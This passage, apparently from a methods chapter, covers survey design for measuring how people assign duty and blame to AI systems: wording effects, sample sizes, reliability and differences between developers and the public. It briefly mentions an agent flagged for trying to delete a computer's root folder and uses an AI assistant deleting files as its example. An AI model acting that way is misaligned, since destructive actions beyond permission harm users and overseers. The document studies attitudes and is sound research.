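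The 11 and 38 percent figures both concern legal rights, but the second question asks respondents to suppose that the AI is sentient and lets them agree without giving anything up, whereas the poll makes them choose between rights and human control. Many people want laws against cruelty to dogs and also want dogs to stay under their owners' control, and the poll has no option for someone who thinks about AI this way. It also does not separate rights from personhood. Nor does it have an option for respondents who think an AI system should have obligations, or be liable for damage, without having rights, so the 77 percent is not evidence that the public sees AI systems as free of duties.

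### Agreement, uncertainty and order

Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, perhaps out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people agree with anything, and the other 80 are evenly split on whether the coding assistant had a duty to check. If the statement is "The assistant had a duty to check", 60 people agree. If it is "The assistant had no duty to check", 60 people also agree, so only 40 seem to believe in the duty. Averaging 60 and 40 gives 50 percent, which is the share of believers among the 80 people who considered the question.

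Longer scales often mix positive and negative statements for this reason. In the German attitude questionnaire reproduced in *Hybrid Panels* (2026), respondents rate both a statement that AI will make the world better and a statement that they have strong negative emotions towards AI. The researchers reverse the scores on the negative items before averaging. This keeps habitual agreement from raising the overall score, but it doesn't reveal how common the habit is. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for the same tendency in AI systems, and its four wordings would work equally well as a split ballot for people. One version offers two options neutrally, one turns the first option into a yes-or-no question, one asks whether the respondent agrees with it, and one asks whether the respondent disagrees. If the first option gets more support in the "agree" version than in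 the neutral one, the format is producing some of that support.

Agreeing with any of the eight statements in the bail study meant attributing a responsibility, so respondents' tendency to agree with statements regardless of content could have raised the AI program's ratings. It should have raised the human judge's ratings about as much, so the differences between the two are safer to interpret than the ratings themselves.

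Offering a "don't know" option and leaving it out both have drawbacks. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, gave participants no neutral option when asking for their views on remote work. It cites 2002 research by Krosnick and colleagues, which found that "no opinion" and neutral options encourage people to skip the effort of deciding. But many people have never considered whether software can have a duty, and if they can't say so, they will pick an answer that the researcher records as an opinion. The simplest solution is to offer the option and calculate how much the unsure responses could change the result. In the June 2026 poll, 12 percent were unsure. If all of them had chosen rights or personhood, support for those answers would have totaled 23 percent, and if all had chosen "tool", support for that answer would have been 89 percent. Either way, most voters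 prefer "tool". If 45 percent had said yes, 40 percent no and 15 percent "not sure", the same calculation would show that the survey had not found a majority for either answer.

Earlier questions can change how respondents interpret later ones. The best evidence comes from *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, a preprint reporting four preregistered studies with 719 UK participants. Participants read stories about humans and machines with low, medium or high sensitivity to their physical surroundings. When they rated only awareness, ratings of both humans and machines rose with sensitivity. When they rated awareness alongside consciousness, the machines' ratings levelled off, and participants judged the most sensitive machines less aware than equally sensitive humans. To check whether any second question would have this effect, another study paired awareness with a question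 unrelated to minds, and the preprint attributes the effect specifically to asking about consciousness. Presumably, respondents who see both words take "aware" to mean something closer to "conscious". The comparison is between separate studies, so randomly splitting one sample between the two versions would be a stronger test.

A survey that asks whether the coding assistant is conscious and then whether it had a duty to check may therefore get a different answer about the duty than one that asks in the opposite order. The direction is hard to predict. Some respondents may reason that a thing without consciousness can't owe anything, while others, having just said it isn't conscious, may feel free to say that it should at least do its job. Randomising the order keeps either effect from biasing the whole survey. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about regulation, randomised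 the order of its blocks of questions on workplaces, policing and warfare. Hou and colleagues did not vary the order of their responsibility scenarios, and list this as a limitation. Randomising only averages the effects of order, however. To see how large they are, the researcher has to report the answers separately for each order, which amounts to another split ballot and requires no extra data.

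### How many people it takes

Split-ballot experiments need more respondents than people tend to expect. Suppose that 36 percent say yes under one wording, about the share of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors who gave the AI some fault, and 46 percent under another. The researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people needed for each wording is

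n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level, 0.84 from the 80 percent power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. Here that is 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.2484) / 0.01, or 376 people after rounding up, and 752 for both wordings. Even then the estimate is rough. If the survey finds exactly 36 and 46 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 17 points. With only 100 people per wording, the survey would probably miss a 10-point difference altogether.

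Showing that the wording matters more for AI than for a human takes a much larger sample, because the result combines the random error in four percentages instead of two. If the four are about equally noisy, the variance doubles, so each of the four groups needs twice as many people as each of the original two. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two wording effects therefore takes about 752 people per group, or 3,008 in total, four times the original sample. If 80 percent say yes about the contractor under both wordings, the contractor's percentages have less random error and about 2,500 people are enough. But if changing the wording shifts the contractor's percentage by 5 points and the assistant's by 10, the difference to detect is only 5 points, and the total rises to roughly 12,000.

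A survey needs far fewer respondents if each one judges both the assistant and the contractor, under one wording. People who are strict about one are often strict about the other, and if the correlation between the two answers is 0.5, the total needed to detect a 10-point difference falls back to about 752. But respondents who see both may judge the assistant by comparison with the contractor, much as they judged awareness differently next to consciousness. A researcher who can't afford to recruit 3,000 people could ask about both in random order and use only the first answers to check whether the comparison is affecting the second.

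### Reporting a range

If several reasonable wordings give different percentages, no single percentage represents what the public thinks. The researcher can choose the wordings before collecting data, then report the result for each with its confidence interval and the exact question and answer options. For the deleted folder, the summary might read: "Between 36 and 46 percent said that the AI assistant had neglected a duty, depending on which of four wordings they read. For a human contractor, the figure was between 80 and 84 percent."

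Random error widens the gap between the highest and lowest results. If 41 percent of the population would say yes to each of four wordings, and 376 people answered each one, the gap would still average about 5 points. Comparing every pair of the four wordings also takes six tests, each of which could show a difference by chance. A simple correction divides the 5 percent significance level by six, which raises the sample needed to detect a 10-point difference from 376 to about 580 people per wording.

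A range of results makes sense only for wordings meant to ask the same thing, such as "had a duty to check", "was obliged to check" and "neglected a duty by not checking". In an invented example, 80 percent of respondents agree that an AI system "should have checked" and 50 percent agree that it "had a duty to check". If some people who agree with "should" are expressing a wish or a demand on the manufacturer, the two figures are answers to different questions and don't belong in one range. The same would apply to ratings of awareness and consciousness.

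Results that vary widely with the wording can still support a firm conclusion. If the human contractor scores well above the AI assistant under all four wordings, the researcher can say with some confidence that people think the contractor has a stronger duty, even though the share who think the assistant has one varies by 10 points.

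## Checking that human respondents judged what the question intended

A survey can get consistent results across several wordings and still not measure the judgment the researcher intended. If most people take "had a duty to check" as a complaint about the manufacturer, they may take "was obliged to check" the same way, and the two percentages will be similar. The cheapest way to find out how people interpret the question is to interview a few of them before the survey starts. After that, a researcher can test whether respondents mean their answers literally, compare the answers with other measures, and check whether the answers predict a choice with real consequences.

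### Asking people how they understood the question

In a cognitive interview, a volunteer works through the draft questionnaire while an interviewer asks how they understand each item. Lima and colleagues held six such interviews before their bail study. In the case of the AI coding assistant that deleted a folder, the interviewer might ask the volunteer to restate "The assistant had a duty to check" in their own words, and then to say whose job the checking was. A volunteer who agrees with the statement but explains that "they should have programmed it to ask first" is thinking of the company rather than the assistant.

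A handful of interviews will catch only common misreadings. If one person in five misreads an item, six interviews have a 74 percent chance of including at least one person who does (1 − 0.8⁶), and fifteen have a 96 percent chance. For a misreading that affects one person in ten, the chances are 47 and 79 percent. So few interviews also can't show how common a misreading is.

A comment box in the main survey lets more respondents explain their answers. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, some mock jurors explained why they gave the AI system a share of the fault. One gave it 12 percent because it had some latitude, or perhaps autonomy. Another gave it 20 percent for repeating confidential text, but kept the figure low because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that." Both answers count as blaming the AI, although the second juror was partly judging how the company had trained it.

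People's written reasons can also leave out what influenced their judgment. After learning of a rule that denies compensation to a victim with half the fault, one mock juror lowered the victim's fault from 50 percent to 49, just enough for the victim to be compensated, and repeated the earlier reasons without mentioning the money.

Interviews can also show that people have misread the story itself. In two experiments for *The AI Double Standard*, Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues described an office assistant who was either a human or an AI, and asked participants which it was. They excluded about 18 percent of the people they recruited, mainly for getting this wrong. The story said the assistant "solves problems" and "does math calculations", and the researchers suspect such descriptions clashed with what people assume about AI. They suggest asking participants to explain why they think the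 assistant is one or the other.

Without that check, the confusion would have made any difference between the human and the AI look smaller. Suppose that 18 percent of each group had the wrong kind of assistant in mind. Each group's average would then include 18 percent of answers about the other kind, and a true gap of 20 points would appear as 20 × (1 − 2 × 0.18), or about 13 points. Excluding these people solves the problem but makes the sample less representative, because those who remain read more carefully than the public does.

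### Testing whether people mean it literally

Respondents who say that an AI system "knew" about a danger may not mean it literally, just as a driver who says that the satnav "thinks" the car is in a river does not believe that the satnav has thoughts.

The philosophers Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested this in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They recruited 614 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that makes its own decisions. The story continued with either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not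 know this". It ended with either a dry season, in which many local people fell seriously ill, or a rainy one, which diluted the fertilizer so that nobody did.

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. Jarvis's knowledge mattered far more than what kind of agent Jarvis was. With the other factors set aside, knowledge explained about 22 percent of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent explained about 4 percent. For wrongness, knowledge explained 19 percent and the kind of agent almost nothing. Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human, but they attributed similar knowledge and desires to all three agents. Stuart and Kneer think this is why participants were willing to blame a robot at all.

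The next screen tested how seriously participants meant it. It showed the story again with four statements, each with its own scale from 1 to 7:

- Jarvis knew he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis "knew" he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis had information that he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis was aware that he'd pollute the groundwater.

The pattern of agreement across the four statements did not differ significantly between the robot, the human and the company. If participants had meant "the robot knew" only as a manner of speaking, they should have shifted from the plain statement towards the one with scare quotes or the one about information when judging the robot. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really mean it when they say that a robot knows something. The preprint of *Guilty Artificial Minds* had predicted the opposite, that participants would say the robot didn't "really"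 know.

The test is too weak to support the conclusion. Participants had just read "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing that Jarvis knew was the right answer to a reading comprehension question, whatever they thought about robots. They also never had to choose between the statements. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so participants could agree with both without taking back the claim that Jarvis knew. They could also agree with the version in scare quotes.

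The human version lets us check whether participants read the scare quotes as intended. If they had, the statement that the employee "knew" would have implied that he didn't really know, and people who had just read that he did know should have rejected it. Yet across all 513 participants, ratings of the plain and quoted statements correlated at 0.967, which could hardly have happened if many people had accepted one and rejected the other. Some of this correlation comes from combining stories in which the employee knew with stories in which he didn't. But that difference explained only about 58 percent of the variation in the ratings, and removing it still leaves a correlation of roughly (0.967 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.92.

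Many participants probably took the quotation marks for emphasis, like those on a shop sign that advertises "fresh" fish. The survey also printed the key words in bold, which would have encouraged that reading. If so, these participants never saw a statement they recognised as figurative, and the experiment could not have detected them retreating to one.

A forced choice would be a better test. Instead of "Jarvis knows this," the story would say that Jarvis had processed the fertilizer's data sheet, which lists the side effect. Participants would then pick one of three descriptions: Jarvis knew, in the same sense as a person who had read the sheet; Jarvis had the information but did not know it in that sense; or Jarvis did not have the information. When the story is about the human employee, nearly everyone should choose the first. If they don't, the options are confusing and the answers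 about the robot mean little. For the deleted folder, the choice could be between "The assistant had a duty to check, as a human contractor would" and "The assistant was designed to check, as an alarm clock is designed to ring, but it had no duty to." These wordings are illustrations and would need their own cognitive interviews.

Earlier studies that Stuart and Kneer review give some reason to expect people to retreat from such judgments. In experiments by Banks, people attributed mental states to robots and humans about equally when the two behaved alike, but roughly 60 percent said no when she asked directly whether the robot had a mind. Shank and DeSanti described an AI that judged a beauty contest and chose almost only light-skinned winners. People were willing to call this wrong, but fewer than half said that a moral violation had occurred. By "wrong", some of them may have meant something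 closer to "incorrect" than "immoral".

It is also possible that participants meant their answers literally but were picturing a futuristic, human-like AI, as the preprint of *Guilty Artificial Minds* suggests. Their answers would then be weak evidence of how they see a chatbot.

### Changing what the robot can understand

A follow-up, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, which appeared in print a few months before the original, provides evidence that people do more than repeat what they have read. Kneer and Stuart told each of 347 US participants about one of three versions of the robot Jarvis. The simplest had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health, and it had no grasp of what people think or feel. The middle version had the missing concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about people's mental states. The most advanced also had something like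 emotions. For example, it had learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery. In every version, Jarvis was aware of a 20 percent chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway.

Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less than the other two. Ratings of those two did not differ significantly, so the quasi-emotions had no detectable effect. Ratings of wrongness were similar for all three robots.

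If participants had just echoed the word "aware", they would have credited all three robots with the same knowledge. But the question was about a risk to health, and the text said that the simplest robot had no concept of health. A careful reader could have given that robot a low rating based on the description alone, without any view on whether robots can know things.

People also take account of a machine's abilities when they speak figuratively. A driver might say that the satnav "knows" about the roadworks if it receives traffic updates, and that it "doesn't know" if its maps are three years old. So the follow-up makes it less likely that participants were answering mechanically, but it doesn't show whether they meant their answers literally.

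In Noh's meta-analysis, people treated some AI systems as moral agents without attributing consciousness or free will to them. Researchers therefore cannot assume that respondents who blame an AI system but deny that it is conscious are speaking figuratively. These respondents may have a concept of moral agency that doesn't require consciousness.

But figurative blame would produce the same combination of answers. Someone who blames a printer for a missed deadline still thinks the printer has no consciousness or free will. Combining many experiments makes the pattern more certain, but it can show which explanation is right only if some of the experiments tested what people meant. Noh also finds that people spread responsibility to users, programmers and manufacturers even when they don't think these people did anything wrong. That sounds more like liability than blame, as when a blameless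 owner pays for a shoe their dog chewed.

### Comparing the answers with other measures

Survey researchers look for both convergent evidence, which is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence, which is a weaker relation with measures of different constructs. For example, two thermometers in the same room should agree, and neither reading should rise because the room gets noisier.

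Banks's scale of perceived moral agency shows why a high correlation needs checking. In the first experiment by Manoli and colleagues, which 727 people completed, a human or chatbot assistant either deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work, or followed normal procedure to install a program it needed. Participants then answered six questions about how likely the assistant was to behave well, such as by saving someone in danger at some risk to itself, and six about how likely it was to behave badly, such as by doing something illegal after an authority figure had forbidden it.

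| Who participants judged | Correlation of Banks's scale with expected good conduct | With expected bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant | 0.65 | −0.56 |
| The human assistant | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 0.52 | −0.34 |
| Human assistants in general | 0.51 | −0.33 |

Manoli and colleagues report these figures as support for their own questions, which they treat as measures of positive and negative moral agency. The correlations are high, but their signs are a problem for Banks's scale. Scores on the scale rose with expected good conduct and fell with expected bad conduct. A con artist has as much moral agency as a nurse, so a measure of moral agency should not fall just because people expect worse behaviour. The pattern would fit a scale that partly measured how good the assistant seemed.

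The misconduct story alone cannot explain the correlation between Banks's score and expected good conduct, which weakens one defence of the scale. The researchers appear to have calculated the correlations across both stories together, and reading about sabotage could both lower Banks's score and raise expected bad conduct. But the published averages and standard errors for the chatbot imply that the choice of story correlated at only about 0.32 with expected good conduct. If the story were the only link between that expectation and Banks's score, their correlation could not exceed 0.32, and it was 0.65. For bad conduct the limit is about 0.59, so the story could account for the observed −0.56 only if it determined Banks's score almost completely. Even among people who read the same story, those who expected better conduct must generally have given higher scores.

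A better defence is that people expect someone who understands right and wrong to act on it. The scale could then measure the capacity accurately and still correlate with good conduct. This may partly explain the chatbot's results, but it works less well for the human. Hardly anyone doubts that an adult office worker can tell right from wrong, so differences in the human's scores can have little to do with that ability. Yet the correlations for the human were almost the same as for the chatbot. A human driver's score on this scale also depended heavily on the driver's choice in the driving experiment by Dong and colleagues.

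Manoli and colleagues also asked how much participants liked the assistant, so the role of liking could be checked directly. If liking correlated at 0.70 with both Banks's scale and expected good conduct, the correlation of 0.65 between those two measures would fall to (0.65 − 0.70²) / (1 − 0.70²), or 0.31, among people who liked the assistant equally. The 0.70 is invented, but the example shows how much of a high correlation can come from a shared impression.

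An experiment could also separate understanding from good behaviour by having respondents rate two chatbots that delete a colleague's files. The first would accurately explain why this is wrong before doing it, while the second would show no sign of understanding. If Banks's scale measures moral capacity, the first chatbot should score higher even though people will probably think worse of it.

Liking seems to be less of a problem in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. Participants rated how fascinating, worrying, likeable and overrated they found robots. Among the 181 who read about the robot, the combined score had a correlation of −0.05 with blame (95 percent confidence interval about −0.20 to 0.09). General feelings about robots can therefore explain little of the blame, although participants could have disliked Jarvis in particular.

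### Separating blame from cause and from the maker

Respondents who assign some blame to an AI system may mean only that it caused the harm. Stuart and Kneer give the example of someone who blames a traffic jam for making them late.

The Jarvis results count against a purely causal reading. The fertilizer pollutes the water whether or not Jarvis knows about it, so respondents who meant only the cause should have ignored what Jarvis knew, yet it made a large difference to the answers. Stuart and Kneer also describe work by Voiklis and colleagues, whose participants justified blaming robots and humans in the same terms, by pointing to the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose, which people don't do when they blame a traffic jam. The average could still include a minority who mean only the cause, and a comparison with an ordinary machine in the same role would help to find them.

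Blame of the maker is harder to separate from blame of the robot, because the same facts can affect both. Kneer and Stuart also asked their participants about the farming company that used the robot. Participants judged the company more harshly when it used the simplest robot, clearly on wrongness and less clearly on blame (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart see a risk that blame moves from a company to its robot as the robot becomes more capable. But the question was about the company's decision to have Jarvis manage the fields, and it is a worse decision to put a robot with no concept of human health in charge of a polluting fertilizer. That alone could explain the difference in the company's ratings, without any blame moving to the robot.

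A cleaner experiment would keep the AI system and its conduct the same and vary only how careful the company was, for example whether it had tested the system properly. If respondents give the AI system a higher blame rating when the company was careless, they are putting some of the company's blame on the AI.

### Allowing for random error in a correlation

Noisy measures can lower the correlation between two related judgments and make them look separate. Nguyen and colleagues correlated the average share of fault that each mock juror gave the AI system with the juror's ratings of agency in AI. The correlation was 0.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.25. They measured agency with two items, on planning and self-control, whose reliability was only 0.60.

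Random error doesn't create or destroy any tendency for two scores to rise together, but it spreads each set of scores out. If a measure has reliability R, the standard deviation of the true scores is √R times that of the observed ones. A correlation divides the shared variation by both standard deviations, so inflated standard deviations make it too small. The correction is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

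where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Nguyen and colleagues report no reliability for the fault shares, so a researcher has to assume one. With 0.60 for both measures, the denominator is 0.60. The correlation becomes 0.12 / 0.60, or 0.20, and the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.42. Other assumptions give somewhat different results.

| Assumed reliability of the fault shares | Corrected correlation | Corrected upper limit |
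|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The interval around 0.12 includes zero, so the study does not show that people who see more agency in AI blame it more. Its upper limit is 0.25, so the scores themselves are at most weakly related, as Nguyen and colleagues say. The corrected figure of 0.20 is a best guess about the judgments behind the scores, and is only as good as the assumed reliability. The corrected upper limit of 0.42 leaves a moderate relation between those judgments possible, so the study does not show that perceived agency has nothing to do with blaming AI.

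The corrected limits are approximate, because the correction treats the reliabilities as exactly known and applies a formula for ordinary correlations to a rank correlation. More importantly, it removes only random error. The mock jurors rated the agency of the AI systems they use every day, not of the one that deleted the data or leaked the manuscript. A juror could think that a homework chatbot has no self-control but that the system in the story had plenty, and the second opinion can't be calculated from the first.

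High reliability doesn't guarantee that a measure is useful either. The two items on experience, about pain and pleasure, had a reliability of 0.92, but 66 percent of the mock jurors answered 0 to both. When most people give the same answer, a measure can be highly consistent and still do little to explain why some of them blame the AI.

### Predicting a choice that costs something

Respondents risk nothing by saying that an AI system had a duty. If they mean what they say about duties, their answers should help predict what they do when they have something to lose.

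Asking respondents who should pay for harm would be a poor test of whether they think an AI assistant neglected a duty, because they could believe it did and still want the company to pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

It might work better to let respondents choose what information to buy. Each would receive a small bonus and could spend part of it to learn one fact before judging the case of the deleted folder. The options might be whether the assistant could have found out that the folder was in use, whether the company had tested the assistant, and what the files were worth. According to the Path Model of Blame, people who think the assistant had a duty should care whether it could have known. They should therefore buy the first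 fact more often than people who said that only the company had a duty, even when both groups gave the assistant the same rating as a cause of the deletion.

This would still be indirect evidence, since a respondent who sees the assistant as a badly designed product might buy the same fact to judge the design. A single purchase is also a noisy measure, so answers to even a good question about duty might predict it only weakly. The researcher should state the expected difference in advance and ask some buyers why they wanted the fact.

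Other explanations for a high rating of the coding assistant lead to different predictions, and a survey can include a test for each.

| Rival explanation | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Metaphor | In a forced choice, people say that a human contractor literally knew or had a duty, but choose the figurative description for the assistant |
| Liking | Ratings of the assistant's moral capacity fall when it behaves badly, although it shows the same understanding of right and wrong |
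| Causal judgment | An ordinary backup program that deletes the same folder gets as much blame, and learning that the assistant couldn't have known makes no difference |
| Blame of the maker | The assistant's blame rises when the company was careless, although the assistant did exactly the same thing |
| Reading comprehension | The gap between the assistant and the contractor changes when the analysis leaves out people who can't say which of them was in the story |

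## Comparing developers, researchers, users and the public

If developers rate an AI assistant as less at fault than the public does for deleting a folder, the two groups may judge the assistant differently, but the difference may also arise because the survey reached an unusual set of developers or because "at fault" means something else to people who build software.

### Who counts and who replies

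"AI developer" can mean a researcher who publishes papers on training methods or an engineer who builds a banking assistant on another company's model. The researcher may never have released a product. The engineer knows which files the assistant is allowed to delete, and may get the blame if it deletes the wrong ones.

Researchers are easier to find because their names are on their papers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compared AI researchers with the US public in May 2024. It drew its researchers from a list of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Invitations offering a $50 voucher reached 9,407 of them, and 582 (6.2 percent) answered at least the first question. The emails said only that the survey was about AI, so people probably didn't join because of a special interest in machine consciousness.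 Of those who described their jobs, 78 percent worked in academia and 18 percent in industry, and PhD students were the largest group, so the results represent academic researchers better than product teams.

A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error, though the answers may still be right. If 6 percent of those invited respond and half of them hold a view, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 3 to 97 percent, depending on what the other 94 percent think. Both extremes are unlikely, and they become less plausible if a researcher finds that respondents resemble the full list in seniority, country and employer.

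Nobody has a comparable list of engineers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) advertised their survey at a conference and a meetup, in an online course and on social networks. They received 306 valid responses and analysed the 86 that described systems in use or on trial. The survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it probably leans towards their own professional contacts. Focusing on working systems suited their aim of learning how teams succeed, but a survey about blame with the same focus would probably miss teams that had withdrawn a product after an accident.

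Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on reducing the risks of their products. The researchers who coded the interviews were also IBM employees at the time, although they developed their themes in discussion with colleagues outside the company. The developers therefore had reason to be careful when talking about responsibility for failures.

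Users are hard to define as a group because almost everyone has used AI. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, about 90 percent had tried generative AI, 41 percent used it at least weekly and 7 percent used it more than once a day. Nearly all the AI researchers had used it too. Many users also have no choice, since 52 percent of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey mainly served the organisation's own employees. An employee who has to work with an assistant may prefer that the assistant or its manufacturer take the blame for a mistake. Asking people how they relate to the particular system (whether they built it, sell it, use it or have never come across it) is more informative than sorting them into "developers" and "users".

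Even for the public, survey results depend on which company recruits the sample. Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample through Prolific, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) tested how much the recruitment source matters by giving the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific's "representative" option and 1,099 people from a nationally representative sample recruited by Ipsos and other panel companies. The two samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the items.

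| Late 2024 | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Had had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Had no experience with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |
| Believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Average on an index of perceived mind in AI | 45.6 | 40.6 |

Statistical adjustment did not solve the problem. People with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it, so the Prolific sample should have scored higher on the index, but it scored lower. So a gap of a few points between AI researchers and a Prolific sample may be no larger than the gap between two samples of the public.

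Developers can have conflicting interests in how they answer. An engineer may want the customer to be at fault, but may also want the product to seem capable of making its own decisions. A survey could measure the effect of these interests by telling a random half of the developers that their own company made the assistant and the other half that a competitor did. If the first group is more lenient towards the manufacturer, their interests are affecting their answers.

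### What each group thinks agency requires

Before offering any definitions, Dreksler and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent the word "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency" and asked which of eight capacities something needs in order to have it. The table gives the percentages for agency, from 191 researchers and 270 members of the public.

| Capacity | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
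| Perceiving and being aware of the world | 76% | 74% |
| Having and acting on desires and preferences | 71% | 69% |
| Intelligence (achieving goals in a wide variety of environments) | 66% | 66% |
| Awareness of oneself as an individual | 54% | 71% |
| Free will (forming intentions and freely making decisions) | 50% | 72% |
| Subjective experience | 27% | 45% |
| Pleasure and pain, or similar states | 25% | 43% |
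| Emotions | 23% | 43% |

The public chose 4.8 capacities on average, and the researchers chose 3.9. A general habit of ticking more boxes can't explain all of this difference, because the groups hardly differ on the first three capacities. They differ by 17 to 22 points on self-awareness, free will and the capacities related to feeling.

These differences could make the groups appear to disagree about AI when they don't. If everyone in both groups agreed that a chatbot had every capacity on the list except free will, and then applied their own definitions, 50 percent of the researchers would say that it had agency, but only 28 percent of the public would. The public's use of the term also differs from that of psychologists. Gray and colleagues separated agency from experience, but the table shows that more than two-fifths of the public said that agency requires emotions. For those people,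 a survey item about how much "agency" an AI system has would partly measure experience.

It is better to ask about each capacity separately, though the answers then vary by capacity. When Dreksler and colleagues asked when AI would probably have each one, 59 percent of the public said it already had intelligence in 2024, compared with 40 percent of researchers. Fourteen percent of the public said it already had and acted on desires and preferences, compared with 26 percent of researchers. So neither group consistently sees more agency in AI. Researchers may know more about what AI can't do. But "environment" is also a technical term in their field for the setting, often a simulation, in which a program acts, and they may have had that meaning in mind when they judged intelligence.

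A later question, shown only to the public, explained "AI" and said that AI systems can act "without explicit human instructions". Researchers had to rely on their own understanding of the term. The phrase may have made AI sound more independent to the public, which would affect the comparison, but the data can't show whether this happened.

Both groups saw the same definition of subjective experience and could reopen it whenever the term appeared. This makes their answers to the later questions easier to compare, although people can still connect the same definition to different beliefs. Among those with an opinion, 65 percent of the public and 35 percent of the researchers thought an AI system would need subjective experience to be as fair a judge as a skilled human. The two groups might therefore imagine quite different systems in a study of AI in the courtroom.

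### The same duties, put to two groups

Dreksler and colleagues also asked both groups to imagine an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience. Respondents then rated how far they agreed that it should have various rights and duties, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| The AI system should... | AI researchers | Public | Gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
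| Be held accountable for its actions | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) |
| Have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 1.29 | 1.43 | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.31) |
| Be expected to behave with integrity, honesty and fairness | 0.96 | 1.27 | 0.31 (0.11 to 0.51) |

The intervals are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Only the interval for the honesty gap excludes zero, and that gap would probably not remain statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Dreksler and colleagues applied. Both groups clearly agreed with all three statements, and any difference between them is modest.

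These results concern a hypothetical AI system with subjective experience. The median researcher put the chance that one existed in 2024 at 1 percent, so agreeing that such a system should have duties doesn't show what a respondent thinks about a coding assistant. The questions also can't show whether people would give duties to a system without subjective experience.

In a dispute over deleted files, the groups that matter most are the assistant's developers and its users. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed mainly academics, Lee and colleagues interviewed only developers, and Pan and colleagues asked developers how they build and test their systems. None of the three studies asked developers and users the same questions about obligations, so they don't show whether the two groups would disagree about what an assistant owes a customer.

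### "Agent" as a name for software

Pan and colleagues define agents as software that combines a large AI model with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out tasks of several steps, and Lee and colleagues use a similar definition. Philosophers such as List use the word to mean something that has intentions, but a developer can call a program an agent in the software sense without any view about whether it has them. Someone who has just sold a house may think of an estate agent, who acts for a client and has duties to them.

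The statement "The agent acted without authority" can mean very different things to different people. A developer may take it to mean that a program used a tool it had no permission to use. Someone who has sold a house may think of an estate agent who accepted an offer without asking. Respondents who have an estate agent in mind may also say that an "AI agent" owes its customer something just because such agents usually do.

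Developers may also mean something weaker by "autonomous" than the public does. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68 percent of the deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Developers also use words for duty in a technical sense. The IBM developers typically wrote "agent policies", instructions in the model's prompt about what the agent should and should not do, and 8 of the 35 worried about agents violating them. One participant's security team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on the computer. A developer who says that this agent "should not have done that" may be blaming it, or may only mean that it didn't follow its instructions.

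The word "responsible" is just as risky. Lee and colleagues mention the RACI matrix, a common planning tool that lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each piece of work. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person answers for the result. A developer used to these definitions could call the assistant responsible for the deletion but think that only the product manager should answer for it.

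The developers interviewed disagreed about who is responsible when an agent fails. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and said that if it worked badly, "the office worker is to blame". Another thought that an employee should not lose their job over something the agent did wrong. A third accepted responsibility for making the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but considered the rest the organisation's responsibility. Fifteen of the 35 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or lay outside what they saw as their own job. This tendency is older than the current generation of AI agents. Lee and colleagues connect it with earlier research, including a 2020 study by Orr and Davis, in which practitioners spread ethical responsibility across networks of people and technology.

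A sample of 35 people at one company can show that developers disagree, but not how common each view is among developers. The remarks also do not make clear whether any of these developers thinks the agent itself can be at fault.

### When equal judgments give different scores

Measurement invariance means that the same items measure the same thing in the same way in different groups. Without it, a difference between developers' and users' scores may come from the questionnaire.

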